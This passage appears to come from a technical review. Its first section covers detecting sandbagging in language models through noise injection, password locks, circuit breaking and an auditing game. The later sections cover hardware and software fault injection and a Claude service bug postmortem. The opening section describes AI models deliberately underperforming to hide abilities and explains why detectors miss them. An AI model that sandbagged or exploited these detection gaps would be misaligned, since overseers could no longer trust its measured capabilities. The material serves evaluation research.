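Roger, who co-wrote the weight-noise paper, added random vectors to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at layer 7 of 28. In one experiment, the model was told to answer like a toddler who can't count. The noise clearly raised accuracy when the model had to answer arithmetic problems immediately. It helped only moderately when the model could reason step by step, partly because such reasoning tended to override the instruction even without noise.

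Noise also made some other concealed answers more common. In one test, a small square marked the correct option in every example. The model followed the squares but usually didn't mention them when asked to explain its choice. It mentioned them more often with noise added.

The harder test used a password-locked model and 32 competition mathematics problems that required written reasoning. Noise brought no improvement with greedy decoding, and even the best of 100 noise vectors brought only a small one with random sampling. Roger then trained the model further on the best 64 of every 640 answers produced under noise, which didn't help either. With the password, the model's performance barely changed until the noise became very strong, so the ability was robust enough, but the noise didn't disrupt the withholding before it damaged the ability.

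Random vectors may be a poor way to search. A comment beneath the post reports that a perturbation trained to have a large effect on later layers raised a password-locked model's score on the same kind of problems from 3% to 23%. Another approach is to strengthen or weaken individual features that a separate network has identified in the activations, but *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging* found this less effective than noise had been in published results.

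### The auditing game

The most demanding test so far is the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues organised. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to identify which ones were withholding ability. Cedar did so on many tasks and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three were decoys that withheld nothing, though two had odd habits such as overusing double negatives.

After 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, the blue team had classified one of the five correctly. It suspected all three decoys and wrote that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. After another 80 hours with permission to train, it had classified two correctly.

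The blue team didn't use noise during the game. The researchers tried it afterwards, when they already knew the answers, and added the noise through small extra matrices instead of to each weight separately. On models instructed to underperform, this reproduced the original finding, with ratios of about 2. On Cedar and Oak, the average ratio was 1.094 for tasks they sandbagged and 1.038 for tasks they performed well on.

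Cedar's average ratio is lower than the prompted models' partly because Cedar imitated a fairly capable model, which limited how much its scores could rise. On BIG-Bench Hard, full recovery would raise its score from 75% to 90%, a ratio of only 1.2, and noise reached 1.25 in its best run. But full recovery on the hacking challenges would have raised its score from 31% to 58%, a ratio of about 1.9, so the low average also reflects ability that noise failed to recover.

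The difference between 1.094 and 1.038 is statistically significant (p = 0.018) but too small to classify individual results. The two sets of ratios had standard deviations of about 0.116 and 0.076. If they follow bell curves, a threshold halfway between the averages would catch about 60% of the sandbagged tasks and wrongly flag about 36% of the others. If sandbagging affected one result in 100, only about one in 60 flagged results would be sandbagged.

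Luck also inflates the ratio because the numerator is the best score from many runs. Suppose a model that withholds nothing averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, and mild noise doesn't lower its average. The best of 20 runs will average about 55.6%, which gives a ratio of 1.11. Auditors can reduce this problem by choosing the best noise setting on one set of questions and measuring the gain on another.

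Noise can also happen to help an honest model that does badly for a harmless reason, for example because fine-tuning has damaged its answer format. This is the other main source of false alarms, and more runs will not remove it. Taylor and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between each ratio and how far the model's performance had fallen below that of the original model they had trained it from. The trend was similar with and without the password. Noise therefore seems to detect underperformance whether or not it is deliberate. Oak improved on two tasks on which the red team had not meant it to sandbag.

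The table compares noise with the main alternatives in the study.

| Method | Cedar | Oak | Honest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed | Some suspicion | Many false alarms |
| Changing the prompt | Missed | 8-point gain on hacking | Often similar or larger gains |
| Probes that look for signs of deception in activations | Clear signal | No useful signal | False alarms, for example from double negatives |
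| Weight noise | Uneven gains | Uneven gains | Decoys not tested |
| Training on one correct example | Full recovery | Full recovery | Some gains, up to 10 points outside tic-tac-toe |

Training on a single correct example was the most effective method, though it could overstate the amount of withholding. It raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges from 28% to 64%, whereas the password raised it only to 41%. Taylor and colleagues judged that noise might have come close to this method with great effort, but with false alarms. This may be generous, since noise was never tested on the decoys, and its comparison group was Cedar and Oak with their passwords.

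Adding noise has the advantage of not needing a correct example, which may be hard to produce for open-ended work. It still requires a test with scorable answers, and it takes a lot of compute. Trying ten noise strengths with ten random seeds each means running the whole test 100 times.

### Missed cases

Noise can fail completely on models that withhold their abilities more thoroughly. Niyigaba and colleagues used noise as a baseline on Mistral models, some with an ordinary password lock and others with a lock that added circuit breaking. Circuit breaking is a form of training that pushes the model's activations far from their original values whenever the password is absent.

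| Method | Password-locked models | Circuit-broken models |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 15.6% and 15.5% | 0.0% and 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 39.2% and 21.5% | 55.2% and 34.0% |
| Method guided by attention heads | 52.3% and 51.6% | 57.1% and 39.2% |

The last method compares attention heads, the parts of a model that combine information from different tokens, when the model is honest and when it sandbags. It targets the heads whose links with related heads weaken most during sandbagging. It performed best, but like the edit by Tan and colleagues, it needs the model's honest behaviour for comparison.

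A flat or falling noise curve is weak evidence of honesty, because noise revealed almost none of the abilities that fine-tuning could recover in the circuit-broken models. Similarly, in Tan and colleagues' own circuit-broken models, editing a single direction failed at every layer, but inserting the key-value cache entries that the password would have produced restored the full ability.

Noise can also miss an ability that the auditor does not think to test. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) points out that sandbagging tests, including noise, start from a guess about which ability the model is hiding. An auditor who tested Oak only on general knowledge could not have found its hidden hacking skill. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) notes that adding noise also requires access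 to the weights, so outside auditors who can only send prompts cannot use it.

### Do trained sandbaggers resemble real ones?

Cedar learned directly when and how to imitate a weaker model. A model that sandbagged on its own initiative might have to work out during a test whether to underperform, on which questions and by how much. Taylor and colleagues suggest that such a model could be easier to catch, because its reasoning might be visible, or harder, because it could adapt to attempts to draw out its ability. They also caution that their models may lack a robust concept of themselves as deliberately underperforming, although the probes found signs of deception in Cedar. The models may therefore fall between honest models that perform badly and genuine schemers.

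The effect of noise depends heavily on how the withholding arose. Noise roughly doubled the scores of models instructed to do badly, but achieved much less when the behaviour had been trained into the weights. Unprompted sandbagging could resemble either case. If a model infers from its prompt that a high score would have unwelcome consequences, its withholding may be as easy to disrupt as instructed withholding, and the Mistral Large result fits that possibility. If long training has ingrained underperformance, Cedar is probably the better guide, and an auditor should expect noise to leave much of the model's ability hidden.

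## Checking that an injected error resembles a hardware fault

Studies of driving systems and language models mostly flip bits in weights or activations. The failure rates they measure apply to a real machine only if a faulty chip would produce similar errors. To check this, testers have to trace faults from the circuits where they start to the network's weights and activations.

### From a faulty circuit to a wrong answer

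Many AI chips multiply matrices in a systolic array, a grid of small arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies a weight by an activation, adds the product to a running total for one element of the output, and passes the numbers on to its neighbours.

Suppose a weight of 3 travels along a row of four units, which multiply it by the activations 2, 0, 5 and 1. The correct products are 6, 0, 15 and 3. A particle flips a bit in the second unit's weight register, changing the 3 to a 7. The first unit has already used the correct value. The second computes 7 × 0, which is still 0, but it passes the 7 on, so the third and fourth units compute 35 and 7. Two output elements are now wrong, by 20 and 4.

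Flipping the same bit in the stored weight would not reproduce this, because the first element would also be off by 8 and the errors would recur whenever the network used that weight again. Flipping a bit in one output element would not reproduce it either, because only one value would change.

In *ENFOR-SA*, Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) simulated such faults in an array of 64 units running ResNet50, an image classifier. Faults in the weight registers of the first column corrupted the layer's output 64% to 72% of the time. Those in the last column, where a wrong weight has no further units to reach, corrupted it 37% to 49% of the time.

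Some faults start in the control signals that each unit receives along with its numbers. One of these signals indicates that new data has arrived. If a fault clears it for one clock cycle, the unit skips a multiplication. Another signal makes the unit take over the running total of the unit above. If it switches on at the wrong time, the unit loses its own total and the error moves down the column. A network-level injector cannot corrupt these signals, because no weight or activation corresponds to them.

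On a GPU, an error passes through registers and program instructions before it reaches the network's values. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* describes a language model run in which a flip in bit 30 changed a register's value from about 0.2 to about 6.8 × 10³⁷. A later multiply-and-add instruction spread the error to a second register, and the model finished with a wrong output and no warning. Other faults corrupt a memory address and crash the program. Invalid addresses, registers and operands accounted for more than 90% of the crashes in that study.

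Many faults never become visible. For one test program, the NVIDIA-led study *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* ruled out 5,418 of 6,925 candidate fault sites because the program's inputs could not trigger a visible fault there. Across all the faults the study simulated, about 28,000 ended in a crash or hang and 25,000 in silent corruption.

The share of hardware faults that silently change the network's answer is therefore a product:

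R = s × c

where s is the share of faults that reach the network's values without a crash, and c is the share of those that go on to change the answer. Flipping one bit of a weight skips the steps that determine s. It measures only c, and only for one pattern of error.

### Four levels of injection

| Level | What the tester corrupts | Realism | Cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation | A physical chip | Highest for particle strikes, but leaves out manufacturing defects | Beam time and special equipment | The chip and a beam |
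| Circuit | Gates or registers in a simulated chip | Includes masking, spreading and control signals | Over three million simulator hours for *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* | The chip's design, usually confidential |
| Instruction | Registers that a running program uses | Includes crashes and wrong addresses, but not masking inside the circuits | About 1,750 GPU-hours for the main language-model experiments | A GPU and a tool that alters its instructions |
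| Network | Weights, activations or operator outputs | Wrong numbers only | Often a few hours | The network |

Radiation tests speed up hardware failures that are normally very rare. A chip that just meets the automotive limit of 10 failures per billion hours fails about once every 11,400 years. In *Demystifying GPU Reliability*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kumas Sastry Hari and colleagues exposed GPUs to neutron beams for the equivalent of more than 13 million years of natural radiation. A chip at the limit would fail about 1,100 times in that period, enough to measure its failure rate well.

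A beam strikes at random, so the tester usually cannot tell where an error began. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) notes that beam tests reveal little about how faults spread inside a chip, because few of its internal signals can be observed. One remedy is to run programs that each repeat a single type of instruction, as in the beam tests described in *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates* (2020). This gives an error rate for each type of instruction tested. The rates carry statistical uncertainty but do not depend on a simulator's accuracy.

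Another remedy is to use a chip whose internal state can be observed. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) ran a small neural network on a reprogrammable chip whose configuration tolerates radiation. The chip's full internal state could be read out, which commercial GPUs do not allow. The beam window at the ChipIR facility was 10 centimetres square, so the researchers positioned the board to keep the chip in the beam and most other critical components out of it.

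Circuit-level simulation lets the tester see everything in the circuit, but it is too slow for large networks. Even the three million hours covered only short test programs on a GPU model with two processor blocks, far fewer than a real GPU has. Instruction-level injection runs on the real GPU, but the tester still has to assume what error a faulty circuit would leave in a register.

### The same protections tested at two levels

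Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*, asked whether instruction-level and network-level tests give the same result for which software protection works best. They tested LeNet5, which reads handwritten digits, and MobileNetV2 and ResNet18, which label small colour photographs. They ran each network unprotected and with three protections that limit how large activations can become (Ranger, Swap ReLU6 and Adaptive Clipper).

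At the instruction level, they held single bits at 0 or 1 in the registers and arithmetic units used by one thread, which is one of the many parallel strands of a GPU program. They tried all 10,496 possible single faults in registers and all 1,536 in arithmetic units. At the network level, they used a modified PyTorchFI to flip one random weight bit per run. They counted a corruption as critical if it changed the predicted category.

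Network-level injection produced critical corruption in at most 10% of runs and never crashed the program. Instruction-level injection produced critical corruption in up to 31% of runs and crashes in up to 47.5%, with the highest crash rate coming from register faults in MobileNetV2. In the unprotected networks, switching to instruction-level injection raised the rate of critical corruption up to threefold in MobileNetV2 and almost twofold in LeNet5, but hardly changed it in ResNet18.

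Part of this gap arises because the two methods imitate different faults. A flipped weight bit imitates a memory error, while a stuck register bit imitates a processor defect, so the results would differ even if each method modelled its fault perfectly. The experiment is good evidence that weight flips are a poor substitute for processor defects, but it does not test how well they represent memory errors.

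The measured effect of the protections also differed by level. In LeNet5, they raised the share of masked weight faults from about 30% to as much as 90%, and Adaptive Clipper did best. Against register faults, Adaptive Clipper raised the masked share by only about 1.5%. In ResNet18, the protections appeared to make little difference in network-level tests, but in instruction-level tests there was more critical corruption with Ranger and Adaptive Clipper than without them. An engineer who relied on the network-level result could install a protection that makes the system less safe.

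The paper gives contradictory rankings for MobileNetV2. The results section ranks Swap ReLU6 first at the network level and Adaptive Clipper first at the instruction level, but the conclusion reverses them. The ranking differs between the two levels in both versions, but readers can't use the paper to choose between the two methods.

### Matching the error rates

A permanent fault can corrupt many values in one run, so comparing it with a single flipped bit is not entirely fair. Esposito and colleagues therefore repeated the network-level tests with more flips. For each stuck bit, they calculated an error rate by counting how often it should have held the opposite value and dividing by the number of times the program used the register. A bit that was wrong 5 times in a million uses had an error rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. They then flipped random bits in the weights or layer outputs at rates from the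 same range.

The table shows the accuracy of the unprotected networks at error rates between one in a million and one in 100,000.

| Network | No fault | Random flips in weights | Random flips in layer outputs | Stuck bits in arithmetic units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 81.28% | 66.56% | 67.36% | 34.32% |
| ResNet18 | 88.14% | 30.66% | 73.99% | 67.27% |
| LeNet5 | 98.00% | 75.54% | 75.12% | 86.20% |

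Even with the rates matched, random weight flips did far less damage than stuck bits in MobileNetV2 and far more in ResNet18, so no single correction factor would work for both networks. This is probably because equal numbers of wrong bits can fall in very different places. A stuck bit corrupts the same bit position every time, in the results of one thread, whereas random flips land on all bit positions, and a convolution applies each damaged weight across the whole image.

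The table omits register faults because none reached this error rate. Esposito and colleagues explain that errors at such a rate make the GPU hang or crash. The figures for the protected versions of MobileNetV2 are less reliable, because the paper gives two different fault-free accuracies for each of two versions. One pair is identical to the figures for ResNet18, which suggests a copying mistake.

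The study has other limits. All three networks are small by current standards, and the instruction-level tests used one consumer GPU. The faults were permanent and confined to one thread, although a defective arithmetic unit would normally serve many threads. Esposito and colleagues had no radiation or circuit-level results to compare with their own. They reasonably expect instruction-level results to be closer to reality because the errors start closer to the hardware, but they did not measure this.

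Their instruction-level campaign took about 96 hours on a single workstation, and the network-level one took about 3 hours on a six-node cluster, so the difference in computation is smaller than the difference in running time.

### Simulating only the affected hardware

Cross-layer methods combine the accuracy of circuit simulation with the speed of ordinary software. They can do this because a transient fault strikes only one small part of the calculation. *ENFOR-SA* is one such tool for systolic arrays.

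It runs the network in PyTorch up to the chosen layer, then rewrites that layer as a matrix multiplication and cuts out one tile, a block small enough for the array to process at once. It sends that tile to a circuit-level simulation of the array, flips a bit in a chosen register at a chosen clock cycle, and puts the result back into the layer's output. PyTorch then computes the rest of the network as usual.

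The tool simulates only the array, not the processor core and memories around it. For the first layer of ResNet50 on an array of 64 units, simulating the whole chip took 1 hour and 16 minutes, while simulating only the array took 5.86 seconds. Across five array sizes, the average speed-up was 569-fold.

*ENFOR-SA* also saves time through the way it injects faults. HDFIT, an earlier tool, adds a fault switch to every assignment in the circuit's code, 632 of them in a 64-unit array, and the simulator has to evaluate them all in every cycle. *ENFOR-SA* corrupts the register next to the target just before the target copies from it. The neighbouring register then receives its own new value, so only the target keeps the error. When Tonetto and colleagues gave both tools the same matrices and faults, the outputs were identical, and *ENFOR-SA* was about twice as fast.

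Researchers injected nearly 42 million faults into ten image classifiers that use 8-bit integers. Circuit-level injection took only 6% longer on average than flipping bits in software, and at most 14.7% longer. Software injection changed the predicted label in 2.98% of cases on average, compared with 0.55% for circuit-level injection.

Two vision transformers account for much of that gap. Software injection overstated their vulnerability about 11-fold, compared with roughly threefold for the eight convolutional networks. It also made the transformer DeiT-T look almost four times as vulnerable as MobileNetV2 (9.95% against 2.67%), although DeiT-T was slightly more robust at the circuit level (0.91% against 1.00%).

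Tonetto and colleagues thus found that network-level injection overestimates the danger, while Esposito and colleagues found that it underestimates it. The difference in faults can explain this. *ENFOR-SA* flips a bit once, and the array masks many of those flips, for example by multiplying the corrupted value by zero. Esposito and colleagues placed a lasting error directly in a register, past the circuits that could have masked it, and the program encountered it repeatedly. Because the direction of the bias depends on the fault, a tester cannot assume that a network-level result overestimates the danger.

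*ENFOR-SA* and HDFIT agree when simulating the same design, but this doesn't show that either simulator matches a physical chip. *ENFOR-SA* also covers only faults inside the array and needs the circuit's code, which makers of commercial GPUs rarely share.

Permanent defects need a different approach because they affect many tiles, all of which the simulator would have to process. Tyagi and colleagues, some of whom work at NVIDIA, simulated defects in the design of the H100 GPU in advance and recorded the error each one caused. They distributed the defects among the chip's units in proportion to silicon area, discarded errors that the chip would have corrected or reported, and built a library of more than 6,000 error patterns to replay during training.

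The error patterns from hardware defects look little like isolated bit flips. A defect in a matrix unit corrupted three-by-three patches of values, flipping the same bit in each value. A defect in an ordinary arithmetic unit left most results correct but produced occasional huge errors, and a defect in a cache damaged an entire row of a matrix.

### Evidence from defective hardware in service

Large operators encounter silent corruption regularly. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate of one event every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, and Meta's report that silent corruption caused six interruptions while it trained Llama 3. Given the length of Meta's run and its number of GPUs, six interruptions is about 280 events per billion GPU-hours. The true rate is probably higher, because this counts only corruption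 that engineers noticed and traced. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* reports that ByteDance and DeepSeek have raised similar concerns. ByteDance warns that one corrupted gradient can contaminate the update for every machine in the run.

Ma and colleagues experimented on 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent corruption. They paired each one with a healthy server and trained the same model on both, using a compiler that fixed the order of every instruction, so any difference had to come from the hardware. After each attention or feed-forward step, they compared the two outputs and replaced the faulty server's values with the correct ones, so that earlier errors didn't affect later measurements.

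Three servers produced no errors in this test. On the worst, an average of 2.9% of the values from the forward attention step were wrong, while on another about four in a billion were. On one server, the average error in a single step exceeded 100 times the correct value. Errors came in bursts separated by long error-free periods. On the two worst servers, errors peaked in the first few steps of training, possibly because starting the run put more load on the system.

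The effect on training was usually small. Errors within a single step changed the gradients by at most 5.1% of their overall size. When Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate, the models' weights drifted from those of the healthy models, but the training loss looked the same. The exception was a server on which the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning. The resulting model scored 0% on a reading-comprehension test, compared with 90.79% for the model from the healthy server. The same server produced normal models for other tasks.

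Measuring the errors also changed how often they occurred, because stopping to compare values after every step of the calculation reduced the load on the chips. One server rarely made errors with these frequent comparisons but made them at every training step when values were compared only once per training step. The sample also contains only servers that the provider's tests had caught. Standard stress tests miss many defective GPUs, as ByteDance found, and those GPUs may behave differently from the ones the tests catch.

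### How measured errors differ from random flips

Field measurements show how often hardware goes wrong but seldom which circuit is responsible. The gate-level simulations in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* connect errors to the circuits that cause them. The 25,000 cases of silent corruption contained about 600 million wrong values, an average of 24,000 per case. An injector that changes one value per run therefore produces far fewer wrong values than the average case in these simulations.

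Of the wrong values, 50.68% were zeros, 1.01% were infinite or "not a number", and 48.31% were other finite numbers. The share of zeros may be specific to the test programs, whose output memory was initially filled with zeros. When a fault stopped a calculation from running, those zeros stayed in place. In a deployed network, the same fault might leave behind values from an earlier calculation, which would be harder to spot.

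Single-bit flips made up at most 40% of the ordinary wrong numbers for any hardware unit. In a study of Alibaba's CPUs, the figure was 72% to 98%, so error patterns measured on one kind of processor do not hold for another. This also casts some doubt on the experiments by Tyagi and colleagues, who drew single-bit flips from their library more often than multi-bit patterns.

The flips were also uneven across bit positions, with low bits flipping most often and exponent bits least. Exponent flips do most of the damage. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* flipped single bits in the inputs of matrix-multiplication instructions and found that only flips in exponent bits measurably affected training. In bfloat16, half of the 16 bits belong to the exponent, so choosing bits at random produces too many exponent errors. But a random injector also leaves out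 the zeros and the thousands of simultaneous errors, so its estimate of the overall damage could be too high or too low.

Wrong values tended to repeat at regular intervals of 2, 4, 8 or 16 memory addresses. GPUs run threads in groups, 32 at a time in this design, and one faulty circuit can serve several threads in a group. Faults in the control circuits corrupted the most values, often 20% to 75% of a processor block's output.

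These statistics describe bits stuck permanently at 0 or 1, but many real defects are intermittent, as the bursts on the faulty servers suggest. The simulations are therefore a better guide to the shape of an error than to its timing.

### Calibrating a network-level fault model

Testers can keep the speed of network-level injection if they base the injected errors on measurements from lower levels. The following procedure combines the methods described above.

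1. Fix the conditions. Choose the chip, the number format, the operators and the type of fault. Ruospo and colleagues warn that error patterns depend so heavily on the hardware and on how it schedules work that nobody can generalise them. Software bugs need a separate model.

2. Collect reference errors. With access to the chip's design, simulate faults in proportion to the area of each unit. Without it, inject faults into instructions on the same model of GPU, or compare a defective device with a healthy one. Use matrices of the same size and content as the real network's.

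3. Count every outcome. Record how many faults the hardware masks, how many crash the program and how many silently corrupt an operator's output. The last count gives s.

4. Store each silent error as a whole pattern, including which values changed, how they changed and which hardware unit was at fault. Drawing the location, the number of values and the flipped bits separately would lose the links between them. If a fault corrupts every eighth value, for example, an error at position 3 has to come with errors at positions 11, 19 and 27.

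5. Replay the patterns in the network and measure c. For permanent defects, vary how often the error recurs, and include bursts.

6. Check the model on layers and inputs that played no part in building it. The calibrated injector should reproduce the reference method's rate of changed answers and its ranking of protections. The results of Esposito and colleagues show that matching the number of wrong bits is not enough.

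7. Multiply by the rate at which faults occur, using beam tests for particle strikes and service records for defects. Repeat the calibration after a change of chip, compiler or number format.

Suppose a tester simulates 10,000 circuit faults. The hardware masks 8,000, another 1,200 crash the program, and 800 silently corrupt an operator's output, so s is 8%. Replaying the 800 patterns changes the network's answer 40 times, so c is 5% and R is 0.4%.

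Suppose also that random single flips in the same network change the answer 1% of the time. A tester who reported 1% as the risk per hardware fault would overstate the true risk, 0.4%, by a factor of 2.5, because that figure ignores faults that are masked or cause a crash. Multiplying 1% by the correct s would give 0.08%, a fifth of the true risk, because single flips change the answer less often than the real error patterns do.

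If the chip has 1,000 such faults per billion hours, the calibrated model predicts 4 silently wrong answers and 120 crashes in that time. The network-level injector would have produced none of the crashes, which in a moving car could be more dangerous than the wrong answers.

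## Checking that an injected error resembles a software bug

The calibration steps in the previous section apply only to hardware faults. Software bugs also put wrong values inside a network, and testers would save a lot of work if one set of injected errors could represent both. TensorFI is meant to provide such a set, but it relies on an assumption that holds only in some cases.

### The equivalence assumption

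Chen and colleagues assume that any fault inside an operator corrupts only that operator's output, so the same flipped bits, random values or zeros can represent a hardware fault or a bug. Narayanan and colleagues keep both causes for TensorFI 2 and add rowhammer attacks, in which an attacker flips memory bits by accessing memory in particular patterns. Their summary of the fault model lists software bugs for both tools, but for TensorFI 2 they explain only how hardware faults and rowhammer attacks corrupt values, not how a bug would.

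Chen and colleagues use "software fault" in a narrow sense. They assume that the network's algorithm and weights are correct, which leaves mainly bugs inside TensorFlow's operators. They also assume that every fault is transient, so running the operator again would give the right result. They cite a 1993 review for the claim that the faults common in mature software are often transient.

The best argument for the assumption is that the rest of the network receives only the operator's output. Suppose an operator should deliver y but delivers y′. The later layers, and any protection that checks their values, compute the same result from y′ whatever caused it. If a range check stops an activation of 10³⁸ that came from a bit flip, it will also stop the same activation if it came from a bug. For any cause c, the probability of failure in a single run is

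P(failure | c) = sum over all y′ of P(y′ | c) × F(y′)

where F(y′) is 1 if the wrong output y′ leads to a failure and 0 if it doesn't. F is the same for every cause, so a tester who has measured it for one cause can reuse it for another.

However, P(y′ | c) may differ greatly between causes, and injecting bit flips doesn't show how often a bug produces each wrong output. The formula also covers only one run, but some protections depend on what happens in the next run or on another machine.

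### What bugs do to a component's output

Chen and colleagues describe their method as interface-level injection and cite *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors* (Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues, 2014), but that study doesn't support using the method to imitate bugs. Lanzaro and colleagues seeded bugs in three widely used software libraries and recorded the errors that reached the programs calling them. They concluded that existing patterns of injected errors were unsuitable for this purpose, partly because real bugs corrupt much more data.

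A larger study by Natella, Winter and colleagues (2018), *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces*, supports this conclusion. They seeded 10,287 bugs, one per run, in ten C and C++ programs from a standard benchmark, including a file compressor, a path-finder and a video encoder. The bugs were of 12 types common in real bug fixes, such as a missing function call, a missing initial value or the wrong variable passed to a function. After each call to the faulty component, a tracing tool recorded all the data that the calling program could reach and compared it with the data from a fault-free run.

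The bugs corrupted this data in 31.8% of runs overall, and the share ranged from 12.8% to 71.5% across programs. About 43% of the bugs had no visible effect, and some of these may not have changed the program's behaviour. Excluding all the bugs with no visible effect raises the overall figure to 55.6%. Natella and colleagues also looked at the runs in which the component returned corrupted data, raised an error signal or did both. In 45.8% of these it returned corrupted data silently, in 38.2% it only raised an error signal, and in 16.0% it did both.

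One result supports TensorFI's assumption that faults leave the order of operations unchanged. The calling program went on to make a different sequence of calls in fewer than 1% of runs, although many runs ended early in a crash.

The amount of corrupted data varied widely. In two game-playing programs, a bug usually produced a pair of wrong integers representing a bad decision. In programs that returned large arrays or graphs, a bug could corrupt several megabytes. Neural network operators also return large arrays, so a bug in one could plausibly corrupt many values at once. TensorFI can corrupt every element of an output, but most campaigns change only one.

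Offsets from the correct value, often small ones, were the largest group of errors, and bit flips were infrequent. This was partly because of how Natella and colleagues counted. When an error fitted several patterns, they chose the one that came first in their list, and bit flips came last. They counted any difference of up to 1,000 in an integer as an offset. Flipping one of the ten lowest bits changes an integer by at most 512, so such errors usually counted as offsets. But 22 of the 32 possible flips in a 32-bit integer change it by more than 1,000, and those were rare. A random bit-flip injector would therefore still produce mostly errors that the bugs seldom caused.

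When testers measure how well a protection works, a high detection rate for bit flips gives little reason to expect a high rate for software bugs. Suppose a layer's activations normally lie between 0 and 40, and a detector raises an alarm above 44. The detector will catch a bit flip in an exponent that produces 10³⁸, but it will miss a bug that adds 1 to every activation.

The programs weren't neural networks, and they worked mainly with integers. Excluding the file compressor, 98.8% of the corrupted values were integers. The few wrong floating-point numbers tended to differ greatly from the correct ones and to fit none of the patterns. The results are good evidence that bit flips don't represent bugs in general, but weak evidence about which errors a faulty convolution would produce.

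The bugs were also artificial, although Natella and colleagues matched their types to those in real software and avoided places where simple tests would have found them. Data corruption accompanied almost every error code in *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors*, but only about 30% of error signals in the later study. Although the later study counted more kinds of signal, the difference suggests that even findings about seeded bugs vary with the programs and the method.

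### When the wrong value is the same

Even if a bug and a hardware fault produce exactly the same wrong value, they may need different protections. In the small braking network from earlier, the second hidden neuron computes

h2 = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.5b)

For the input (1, 2), h1 is 1.0 and h2 is 0.5, and the car brakes because h1 is larger. If a programmer leaves out the minus sign, h2 becomes 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, and the car continues. A particle strike that flips bits 22 and 23 of the correct value also turns 0.5 into 1.5, so the later layers compute the same scores in both cases.

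Now suppose the car runs the calculation twice and raises an alarm if the results differ.

| Cause | h2 in the first run | h2 in the second run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.5 | 0.5 | The runs agree, and the car brakes |
| Particle strike in the first run | 1.5 | 0.5 | The runs differ, and the car raises an alarm |
| Missing minus sign | 1.5 | 1.5 | The runs agree, and the car continues |

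Adding a third run and taking a majority vote wouldn't help, because all three runs would repeat the bug. Running the same program on a second chip would expose a defect in the first chip, but not a bug in the program. If a tester imitated the missing minus sign by injecting 1.5 into only one run, the comparison would detect it every time. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the comparison catches the real bug, which it always misses.

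TensorFI assumes that bugs are transient, which hides this problem. Chandra and Chen (2000), in *Whither Generic Recovery from Application Faults?*, classified faults in open-source software using bug reports and source code. They found that 72% to 87% of the faults didn't depend on the operating environment and were therefore deterministic. Only 5% to 14% depended on transient conditions that a retry might have avoided. Bug reports may undercount transient faults, because developers struggle to diagnose a failure they can't repeat. Even so, these figures make it unsafe to assume that most bugs disappear on a retry.

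How often a bug causes failures depends on how often its triggering input occurs, not on a rate of physical faults. The missing minus sign makes the car continue for every pair of positive inputs, so ordinary testing would find the mistake immediately. Bugs that reach customers usually have rarer triggers. If a trigger appears in one camera frame in a million, a car processing 30 frames a second will encounter it about once every nine hours. Every car with the same software has the same bug, so a fleet can fail in the same way in the same situation, whereas particle strikes affect cars independently.

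Some bugs may give an array the wrong shape, skip a layer or stop the program, rather than produce a wrong number in an otherwise normal calculation. A bug in training can leave every weight different from what the developers intended, and the golden run would use the same weights.

### Three bugs in the Claude service

The bugs in Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem show how varied software faults can be. Its engineers began investigating in late August, after users had complained for weeks about worse answers, and found three overlapping faults in the systems that run the Claude models.

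A routing error that began on 5 August sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer prompts. At first it affected about 0.8% of that model's requests. A routine change on 29 August to how traffic was distributed made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had far more trouble than others. About 30% of people who used the programming tool Claude Code during this period had at least one misrouted message.

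The second fault was the optimisation that made stray Thai and Chinese characters appear. The third, the compiler bug that affected the choice of the next token, had a longer history. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software for Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable token when random sampling was off, and added a workaround. Engineers later traced that problem to a mismatch in precision. The model computed probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler converted some operations to 32-bit numbers, so different steps could identify different tokens as the most probable.

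As a simplified example of how a token can disappear, suppose the top token has a probability of 0.501. One step works in 32 bits and sets the cut-off for keeping a token at 0.501. Another step works in bfloat16, which rounds the token's probability to 0.5. The token now falls below the cut-off, so the program discards it.

In late August 2025, Anthropic fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper bug. The software saved time by using an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The failures also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on, so an injector's hook or a logging step might have made such a bug disappear. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next,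 as with an intermittent hardware defect. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so comparing implementations could expose the bug where repeating the calculation might not.

| Fault | Closest injection |
|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Misdirect requests in a test copy of the service |
| Improbable tokens given a high probability | Raise the scores of a few unsuitable tokens |
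| Most probable token dropped | Remove that token from the list of candidates |

A forward hook could imitate the dropped token. The following pseudocode assumes, for illustration, that the bug occurs only with a batch size of 8.

```
function drop_top_token(layer, input, scores):
    if number_of_rows(scores) != 8:
        return scores
    faulty = copy(scores)
    for row in faulty:
        row[index_of_largest(row)] = -infinity
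    return faulty
```

This error recurs whenever its condition holds, unlike a single bit flip. If "Canberra" scores 12.0 and "Sydney" 11.2, the model will never choose "Canberra" in repeated runs with a batch of eight.

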